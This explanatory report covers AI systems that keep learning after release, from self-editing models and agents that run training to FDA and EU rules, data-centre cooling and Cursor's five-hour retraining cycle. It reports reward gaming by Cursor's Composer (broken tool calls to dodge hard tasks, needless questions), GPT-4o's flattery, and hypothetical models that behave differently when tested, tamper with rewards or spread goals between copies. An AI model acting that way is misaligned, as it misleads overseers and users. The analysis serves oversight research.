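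The architecture combines this with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. If one block updates every 16 tokens and another every 4,096, then over a document of 8,192 tokens the fast block updates 512 times and the slow block twice. The fast block adapts to the current document, while the slow one preserves older knowledge. An ordinary transformer is the special case with a single block that never updates.

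Behrouz and colleagues point out that a block with a learning rate close to zero stays close to its starting state, which can be an existing pretrained model. They used this to convert Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, training them on a further 15 billion tokens. On all three datasets tested, the converted models classified texts more accurately than models that relied on in-context learning. An operator could freeze the slowest blocks of such a model and let only the fast ones learn.

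Deleting a lesson is harder than in Titans. When a block overwrites something, a slower block may still hold it, and later updates can bring it back. Behrouz and colleagues count this as protection against forgetting, but it could also restore a mistake that the operator had removed from one block. In one version of the design, each block resets at the end of its context to a starting state learned by the next slower level. If that level is still learning, the block may reset to a different state each time. The operator therefore needs a saved copy of every level, including the momentum terms.

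Behrouz and colleagues conclude that such a system has no clear boundary between training and use. A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), brings back a boundary of sorts by adding a separate phase, inspired by human sleep, in which the model consolidates recent memories into a more lasting form. This could help an operator, who would have a regular chance to test the model before new lessons become permanent.

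Self-modifying updates can also be unstable, because a change to the memory that sets the learning rate affects every later change. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, found this when they built an image recognition model on the same principle. With the original update, its calculations broke down early in training. They fixed this with a soft cap on the step size:

cap = (1 − retention) ÷ distance between key and value

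step used = cap × (1 − exp(−requested step ÷ cap))

Retention is the share of the old memory that the model keeps. With a retention of 0.9 and a distance of 0.5, the cap is 0.2. A requested step of 0.02 is reduced only slightly, to 0.019, while a requested step of 10 is reduced to 0.2. The cap and a second limit, which rarely took effect, together guarantee that the memory never grows in overall size while the model scans an image. The memory resets to its learned initial state for each new image.

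This protects the calculation but gives the operator only limited control over what the model learns. The model sets its own retention, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the cap from 0.2 to 1. A memory's contents can also change completely without the memory growing. To set a firm limit, an operator would have to add a fixed maximum step.

Keeping some of these settings out of the model's reach may reduce accuracy only slightly. A version with 22 million parameters classified 82.3% of images correctly when everything was adaptive. When Peng and colleagues fixed the rules for the learning rate and retention after the outer training, as in Titans, accuracy was 82.0%. But a single image gives the model little time to adapt, so the benefit of keeping everything adaptive could be larger for an agent that works on one project for weeks.

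### Models that write their own training data

The memories in these designs are usually temporary. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to make lasting changes to their own weights. In their system, SEAL, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training data and sometimes training settings. The software trains a copy of the model on the self-edit and tests the copy on a task. An outer loop then reinforces the self-edits that led to better results. PPO and GRPO were unstable here, so the researchers trained the model to imitate its successful self-edits instead.

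In one experiment, the model chose its own training settings. Its tasks were puzzles from the ARC benchmark, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The model could rotate, flip or resize the examples to make more training data. It also chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to learn from every token or only from the answers.

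| Method | Who chose the training settings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the input, no training | Nobody | 0% |
| Self-edits before reinforcement learning | The model | 20% |
| Self-edits after reinforcement learning | The model | 72.5% |
| Hand-designed training | People | 100% |

Reinforcement learning clearly taught the model to choose better self-edits, but the test was small, with a 1-billion-parameter model, 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles. With five self-edits per test puzzle, the success rates correspond to 29 and 8 out of 40. Zweiger and colleagues had also selected puzzles that the model could solve with good settings, so the 100% is a ceiling set by that selection. Even so, people's settings worked better than the model's, and an operator who kept choosing the settings would not have lost any performance.

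In the other experiment, people tuned the training settings and the model only wrote the data. A 7-billion-parameter model had to answer questions about short passages without seeing the text. It answered 32.7% correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Accuracy rose to 39.7% when it also trained on its own lists of the passages' implications, and to 47.0% after reinforcement learning improved those lists. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. An operator who sets the learning rate but lets the model write the data therefore gives the model much of the control over how much it learns.

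The operator also has to watch for effects that the outer score doesn't measure. The score counted correct answers about the passage, so a self-edit that also taught something false would not have lost points unless a question touched on it. Self-edits can also damage earlier learning. As the model learned from a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. And because a self-edit's effect depends on the current weights, one that was harmless before may do damage after several other updates.

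SEAL still leaves the operator with a lot of control. People write the menu of settings, define the score and decide whether to install an update. The updates use low-rank adapters, so the operator can remove them if the original weights stay frozen. The software already spends 30 to 45 seconds training and testing a copy for every self-edit, so a short safety test could run at the same point. But the half-hour test with 1,840 harmful requests would take about 50 times as long as that training and testing.

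Some extensions that Zweiger and colleagues suggest would reduce the operator's control. A model could write its own test questions for passages that come without any, or update its weights while reasoning about a problem. If a model writes both its training material and its test questions, the operator no longer fully controls the score that shapes its learning.

### Agents that look after training runs

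SEAL's model picked from a short list of options, but a general coding agent with access to a training program can change any line of it. By 2026, such agents were doing a good deal of AI companies' research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much coding agents speed up AI research and where they still do badly. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

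An agent can monitor a run without choosing its settings. If it notices entropy collapsing, it could alert an engineer, pause the run, or raise the entropy coefficient and continue. Only the last of these takes the choice of a setting away from the operator, and a success rate for monitoring doesn't measure how well the agent would make that choice. At a 79% success rate per task, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row about 9% of the time, if failures were independent. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

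Operators may still be tempted to let agents act on what they see. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on agents, and nobody can read every step of that much work.

A numerical tuner can't exceed a cap written into the training code, but an agent that can edit the code can raise the cap. The operator can put the limit somewhere the agent can't write to, such as a separate service that launches runs and rejects any learning rate outside an approved range. Computing budgets and the power to stop a run also belong outside the agent's reach. In one respect the agent is easier to oversee than a tuner, because it can explain why it changed a setting. The explanation may be wrong, but an engineer can check it against the logs.

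### The case against learning after release

In 2026, AI safety researchers argued more broadly that learning after release weakens developers' control over what a model values and how it behaves. Before release, a developer can choose the training tasks and remove any that reward bad behaviour, but a released agent learns from whatever work people give it, and nobody has chosen that work for its effect on the agent's character. Similarly, a consultant who bills by the hour may start to exaggerate the hours, and a salesperson may grow more manipulative with practice.

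An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for a process in which an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. The standard example is a person who starts with everyday moral rules and becomes a strict utilitarian. An agent that keeps asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing might eventually ask the same about its main goals, and could save the answer if it had lasting memory. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because an agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without questioning the goal, and developers may train it not to question its instructions.

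Shared memory would let such changes spread. Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, argues that a desire for long-term influence is particularly likely to spread between copies of a model, because any copy that has it has a reason to pass it on. A weak form of spreading has already occurred without shared memory. The writer Adele Lopez documented chatbot personas that encouraged users to paste certain prompts into new chats and post them online, where other people picked them up.

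The other half of the argument is that an agent that keeps learning can change after its safety training and testing. Today, a model's weights stay fixed once that work is done. A tester can fill an agent's memory with artificial experiences, but it is hard to imitate months of real work in which each event led to the next. Filtering dangerous information out of the pretraining data also protects less if the agent can learn it later. Someone could supply it one harmless-looking piece at a time, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once.

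Chan adds that current tests are too expensive to repeat continually. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute, for a total of 720,000 updates a day. Testing only a few of these updates would be risky, because Bakman and colleagues' models passed their tests and then failed after a single update.

### Bounded and readable updates

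How serious these problems are depends largely on the kind of update. An update process is bounded if it can't carry the agent arbitrarily far from the version that people tested. It is readable if people can see what the agent has learned, as they can in a text file. The researchers worry most about updates that are unbounded and opaque, especially if many copies share them. Both properties are matters of degree:

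| Kind of learning | What limits the change | What people can read | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Length of the input | The input | Clear the context |
| Memory files | File size, if the operator sets a limit | The notes | Delete the notes and any copies |
| Titans | Length of the context, any cap on step size | Little | Restore the starting memory and clear the surprise record |
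| Nested Learning's slow blocks | Learning rate and update interval | Little | Restore a saved copy of every level |
| SEAL's self-edits | Menu of settings, number of updates | The training data | Remove the adapter |
| Agents that edit training runs | Permissions and computing budget | The code changes | Return to an earlier checkpoint |

A filter or a person can inspect what an agent has kept as text, which is a clear advantage. But limiting the amount of text only roughly limits the agent's behaviour. A 5,000-word notes file is tiny compared with a model's weights, yet it can contain a one-sentence instruction to ignore every failed test. Text is also easier to copy. An agent whose acquired personality is stored in a few files can start another copy of itself on any suitable model, without anyone having to steal the weights.

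Developers may voluntarily avoid the worst combination, unbounded and opaque updates. The researchers who made the argument think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will release agents with such updates to the public, particularly if agents that learn through text can do most office work. Companies might use the riskier agents internally and release tested snapshots. The danger would then remain inside the companies, where the agents would work on the hardest research problems. This restraint could also fail if developers of open models released unbounded learners that proved much more capable.

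Continued learning could also help with safety. If an agent's memories were readable, people could monitor them alongside its reasoning and actions. Some think an agent's choice of what to remember will reveal its values better than its answers do, because the choice is harder to fake. If an agent misbehaves in a new situation, the developer could train it on that case within a day. Developers might also add a little training in good character before each day's redeployment. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better, if it was honest.

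One critic thought the argument left out an important danger, that an agent might tamper with its own reward. The reply was that a model can also do this in ordinary training, and that an agent can learn after release without access to its reward. Both sides agreed that continued learning makes tampering more likely, since developers may give such agents more control over how they learn. This gives operators a reason to keep the reward signal and the off switch for learning on a system the agent can't change.

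Chan is more hopeful and replies that continual learning could avoid these problems if researchers solve it in the right way. People hold some beliefs, such as basic values and rules of logic, much more firmly than others, and update the rest around them. A network might do the same if developers could protect a stable core while the outer parts kept learning. Updating blocks at different speeds is a step in that direction, but the slow blocks don't necessarily contain the model's values.

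In the meantime, Chan suggests checks that need little enough computation to run all the time. Classifiers can screen an agent's behaviour during use, and those that use the model's internal activity as input perform about as well as separate language models with a fraction of the computation. Testers can also check for behaviour that should stay the same whatever the agent learns. Traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them equally by day and by night in both years. A tester can check this without knowing the current law. Chan doesn't expect either method to be enough.

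Frequent testing can also make the tests less informative. An agent that keeps learning while people test it may adapt to the tests in particular. An operator can avoid this by testing a copy of the agent and then discarding the copy, as long as the results never reach anything the working agent reads or trains on.

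## Rules and practice for systems that keep learning after release

Regulators have mostly let AI companies set the learning rate and have focused on which changes may reach the public. US medical device law does this in the most detail. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has also allowed a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

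### Medical devices that change by plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

1. A description of each planned change, including how often updates will happen and whether people or software will install them.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
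3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The current edition of the FDA's guidance, from 2025, keeps these three parts. The guidance is voluntary, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

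Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software tells a nurse or other non-specialist how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA created a new category for it, in which manufacturers must state how large a change could be before it might significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and how they will test smaller changes.

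In a hypothetical example from the FDA, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. If a retrained version gives significantly fewer false alarms, and the test is large enough to rule out a detection rate below 88%, the manufacturer can release it. The manufacturer then updates the label, tells users and records the change.

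If the retrained model could also predict emergencies before they began, the manufacturer would need a new authorisation to advertise this. The plan doesn't cover such predictions because it contains no method for testing them.

The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original as well as the previous one, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed. Manufacturers must also keep the test data away from the people and software that train the model. If an update fails for a reason they can't resolve, they must record the failure and leave the update out. Repeated testing can still let a worthless update through. If each one has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a manufacturer that tries 20 has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse.

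Devices that update themselves can qualify too. The FDA calls this continuous learning and suggests that manufacturers set "guardrails" on the range of automatic updates. Manufacturers also have to state whether every device will get the same update or each hospital's copy will adapt to its own patients. Local learning creates many more versions to monitor, since 200 hospitals with monthly updates would produce 2,400 a year.

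The FDA comes closest to regulating the learning rate when it asks manufacturers to explain why they plan to change hyperparameters, the optimiser or the loss function for retraining. But it sets no maximum for any hyperparameter, so a manufacturer could use a high learning rate and still release the retrained model if it passed the planned tests.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has similar rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning, changes the provider determined in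 advance and documented don't count as substantial.

This resembles the FDA's approach, but often with less outside scrutiny. For most high-risk systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the provider does the assessment itself. It therefore needs no one else's approval to decide which future changes to allow, although the authorities can check its documents later.

Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a recruitment tool might learn from the performance of the people an employer hires on its advice. If it wrongly gives graduates of one college low scores, the employer never hires them and the tool never gets evidence of its mistake. A greedy agent that has settled on an inferior action fails to correct itself for the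 same reason.

The employer could break this loop by interviewing a few rejected applicants at random, which is a form of exploration. An exploration rate of zero could therefore make it harder to comply with Article 15.

Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had been published by then.

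### Machines and aircraft

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for machine behaviour that changes through learning. Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

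A robot arm with movement limits could learn a faster route between two shelves but not one that reaches over a walkway. Its learning rate could be high as long as the limits held. This is a sensible way to regulate physical danger because the manufacturer can enforce the limits with a mechanical stop or a separate controller that the learning algorithm can't change.

The AI Act would also have applied to much of this machinery. But the Omnibus moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves most requirements to the laws of each sector, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains. The European Union expects those laws to include matching requirements "in due course". Until then, the main requirements for makers of learning machines are those in the Machinery Regulation.

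The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took a stricter approach in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which covered only models whose weights stay frozen after approval and left learning in operation out of scope. A manufacturer could still collect flight data, retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

| Rules | What the maker fixes in advance | What may change after release | Limit on the learning rate |
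|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Planned changes, tests and pass marks | Anything in the plan that passes its tests | None, but the maker explains changes to training settings |
| EU AI Act | Planned changes to the system and its performance | Planned changes, and others that aren't substantial | None |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Task, movement space and limits of safety functions | Behaviour within those limits | Only if changing it could create a hazard |
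| EASA's 2024 guidance | The approved model | Nothing during operation | Zero during operation |

Regulators have good reason not to set a maximum learning rate. The same rate allows very different amounts of change under different optimisers, and even a small update can alter behaviour a great deal. Limits on how much a system changes and on its test results relate more directly to harm, but they protect people only from dangers that someone thought to measure.

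### Cooling a data centre

Google has let learning systems control cooling equipment within limits that people set. In 2018, Nevena Lazic and colleagues described a reinforcement learning agent that regulated temperature and airflow in one of the company's large data centres. The agent began with little knowledge of the building, so it had to try different fan speeds and water flows to learn their effects. It explored by making small random changes:

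next setting = current setting + random change, kept between a minimum and a maximum

People chose the minimum and maximum for each setting and the largest change allowed in one step. If a fan runs at 50% and the largest change is 2 percentage points, the next speed will be between 48% and 52%. Ten steps could raise it to 70% at most. Within these limits, the agent could try new settings constantly without suddenly switching off the cooling.

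After a few hours of exploration, the agent controlled cooling on the server floor safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers. Exploring in small, safe steps works well for cooling because temperatures change gradually and engineers already know which settings are safe. It would be much less useful for an agent that deletes files, because a deletion can't be divided into such steps.

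Google and its AI company DeepMind reported in 2018 on a system that ran cooling equipment in several data centres. Every five minutes, it predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose the one with the lowest predicted use that met the safety constraints. A local control system then checked the action against the operators' own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and if the AI system failed, the local controls took over automatically.

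Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system gathered data. The engineers deliberately limited it to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, which reduced the savings somewhat but made it more reliable. The operators protected themselves mainly by restricting the system's actions and having a working fallback, so they didn't need to predict what it would learn.

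### Retraining a coding model every five hours

A coding model has no equivalent of a safe range of fan speeds, so its developer depends more on testing. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the coding company Cursor retrained its Composer model on live use. Each cycle worked as follows:

1. Users worked with the current version and generated billions of tokens.
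2. Cursor turned their reactions into rewards, for example according to whether they kept the model's edits.
3. The training software updated all the model's weights.
4. Cursor ran a set of tests to look for significant declines in performance.
5. If the results were good, the new version replaced the old one.

The cycle took about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 30 versions a week. The short cycle helped training because nearly all the data came from the version about to be updated. In a comparison with live users, the share of edits that stayed in their code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster.

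Cursor released a rapid series of separate updates, and the weights stayed fixed between them. The five-hour cycle left enough time to run a half-hour safety test, like the one with 1,840 harmful requests, on each update before release. But such a schedule leaves people little time to investigate an odd result.

Composer also learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. It reads files and runs commands by writing instructions called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail.

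Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a broken call scores 0. A real attempt then averages −0.6 on a task with a 20% chance of success, which is worse than a broken call, and 0.6 on a task with an 80% chance, which is better. The model therefore had an incentive to avoid the hard tasks, on which it most needed practice. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This problem was harder to recognise because a good assistant should ask when a request is unclear. But the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

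Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating more likely but also harder to hide. A model that exploits a simulated test just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done. That is a fair point about broken tool calls and needless questions, but it doesn't apply to behaviour that users like or can't see, such as flattery or a subtle security flaw in code that appears to work.

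Cursor also plans to train on longer tasks and tailor versions of its model to particular organisations. On longer tasks, users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit, so the feedback would be clearer but less frequent. Tailored versions would fit their users better but give Cursor more models to test.

### The flattering update of April 2025

User approval misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

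The model wasn't learning during conversations. OpenAI had trained it separately, partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had made other changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The FDA asks device makers to assess this kind of combined effect before release.

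OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version in a live trial. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but none of the release tests measured flattery. The company chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

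Changing the instructions was faster than restoring the old weights, but the rollback was still fairly simple because there was only one recent update to remove. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would have released nine or ten more versions during the two days OpenAI spent monitoring this one, and would then have had to work out which version introduced the fault. No rollback could undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

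OpenAI responded by adding tests for flattery and treating behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned to give testers' judgement more weight and to let some volunteers try updates early. These changes address the main failure, which was the lack of a clear rule for acting on a warning. A lower learning rate might have made the updated model less flattering, but the reward would still have encouraged flattery.

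### When a test result goes out of date

OpenAI's tests missed an existing fault. If a model keeps learning after release, even a perfect test eventually becomes out of date because the model has changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months.

The assistant might pick up hacking techniques from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also become less willing to refuse. Most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so a model that learns from user satisfaction will gradually give in more often. If 99% of 100,000 objections are legitimate, giving in every time would please 99,000 people and help 1,000 others do harm. The assistant might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary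 use.

The Initiative compares the loss of validity to a half-life. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of breaking a particular safeguard. After 69 updates, the chance that the safeguard has broken is about 50%. That would take 69 years with one update a year, but about two weeks with one every five hours. Real updates won't have a constant, independent risk, but the example shows why the number of updates matters as well as the time since the last test.

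Wilf-Townsend, a law professor, points out a related problem for laws that apply only to certain models in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025). The AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, both use the amount of computing power used in training as a sign of how capable a model is. That figure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities during use. An audit before release could also miss a dangerous skill that the model later acquires in a university laboratory.

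This objection is strongest against laws that treat a model as a finished product. Change control plans already allow for later versions, and Cursor tested every version before release. Wilf-Townsend wrote that, as of December 2025, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use as a person does. Regulators therefore had some time to prepare, although Cursor was already updating one of its models several times a day.

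### Limits on drift and continuous checks

The Initiative suggests four responses. The first is to limit how far a model may drift from the tested version, and to require a new evaluation if the model exceeds that limit. How well this works depends heavily on how regulators measure drift. Suppose one request in 100,000 asks for help with a serious crime, and the model switches from always refusing these requests to always answering them. Its average behaviour has changed by only 0.001%, but at a million requests a day it would give ten harmful answers. A useful limit would have to measure behaviour on dangerous requests separately.

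Developers could also keep detailed logs of what a model learned after release. Investigators could use these to find the cause of a fault, as they use flight recorders after a crash. But a single Cursor cycle drew on billions of tokens, so people could read only a tiny sample. The logs would also contain users' private work.

Another suggestion is to separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts responsible for safety. An operator could then set a high learning rate for the learning parts and a rate of zero for the safety parts. This assumes that safety behaviour depends on a separate set of weights, which researchers still dispute.

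The last proposal is continuous certification, in which regulators can check a model's behavior at any time instead of approving it once. This would catch some changes much sooner, but it would be expensive, and Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring each person's version of a model could seriously invade their privacy.

Frequent checks might take less work if researchers looked inside the model. If they knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They might even find damage before it affected the model's answers. But the Initiative acknowledges that current methods mostly describe a fixed model. A feature may play a different role after an update, so researchers first need a reliable way to track features as the weights change.

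Even good monitoring doesn't settle who is responsible for a harmful change. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that trains a model not to discriminate by race. A software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably couldn't have detected or prevented it.

Wilf-Townsend raises the option of regulating how developers allow their models to change. This makes most sense if the developer still hosts the model and controls its updates, because the developer can then limit learning, test new versions and restore old ones. If the insurer runs the model on its own computers and can change the limits on learning, it should take more of the responsibility.
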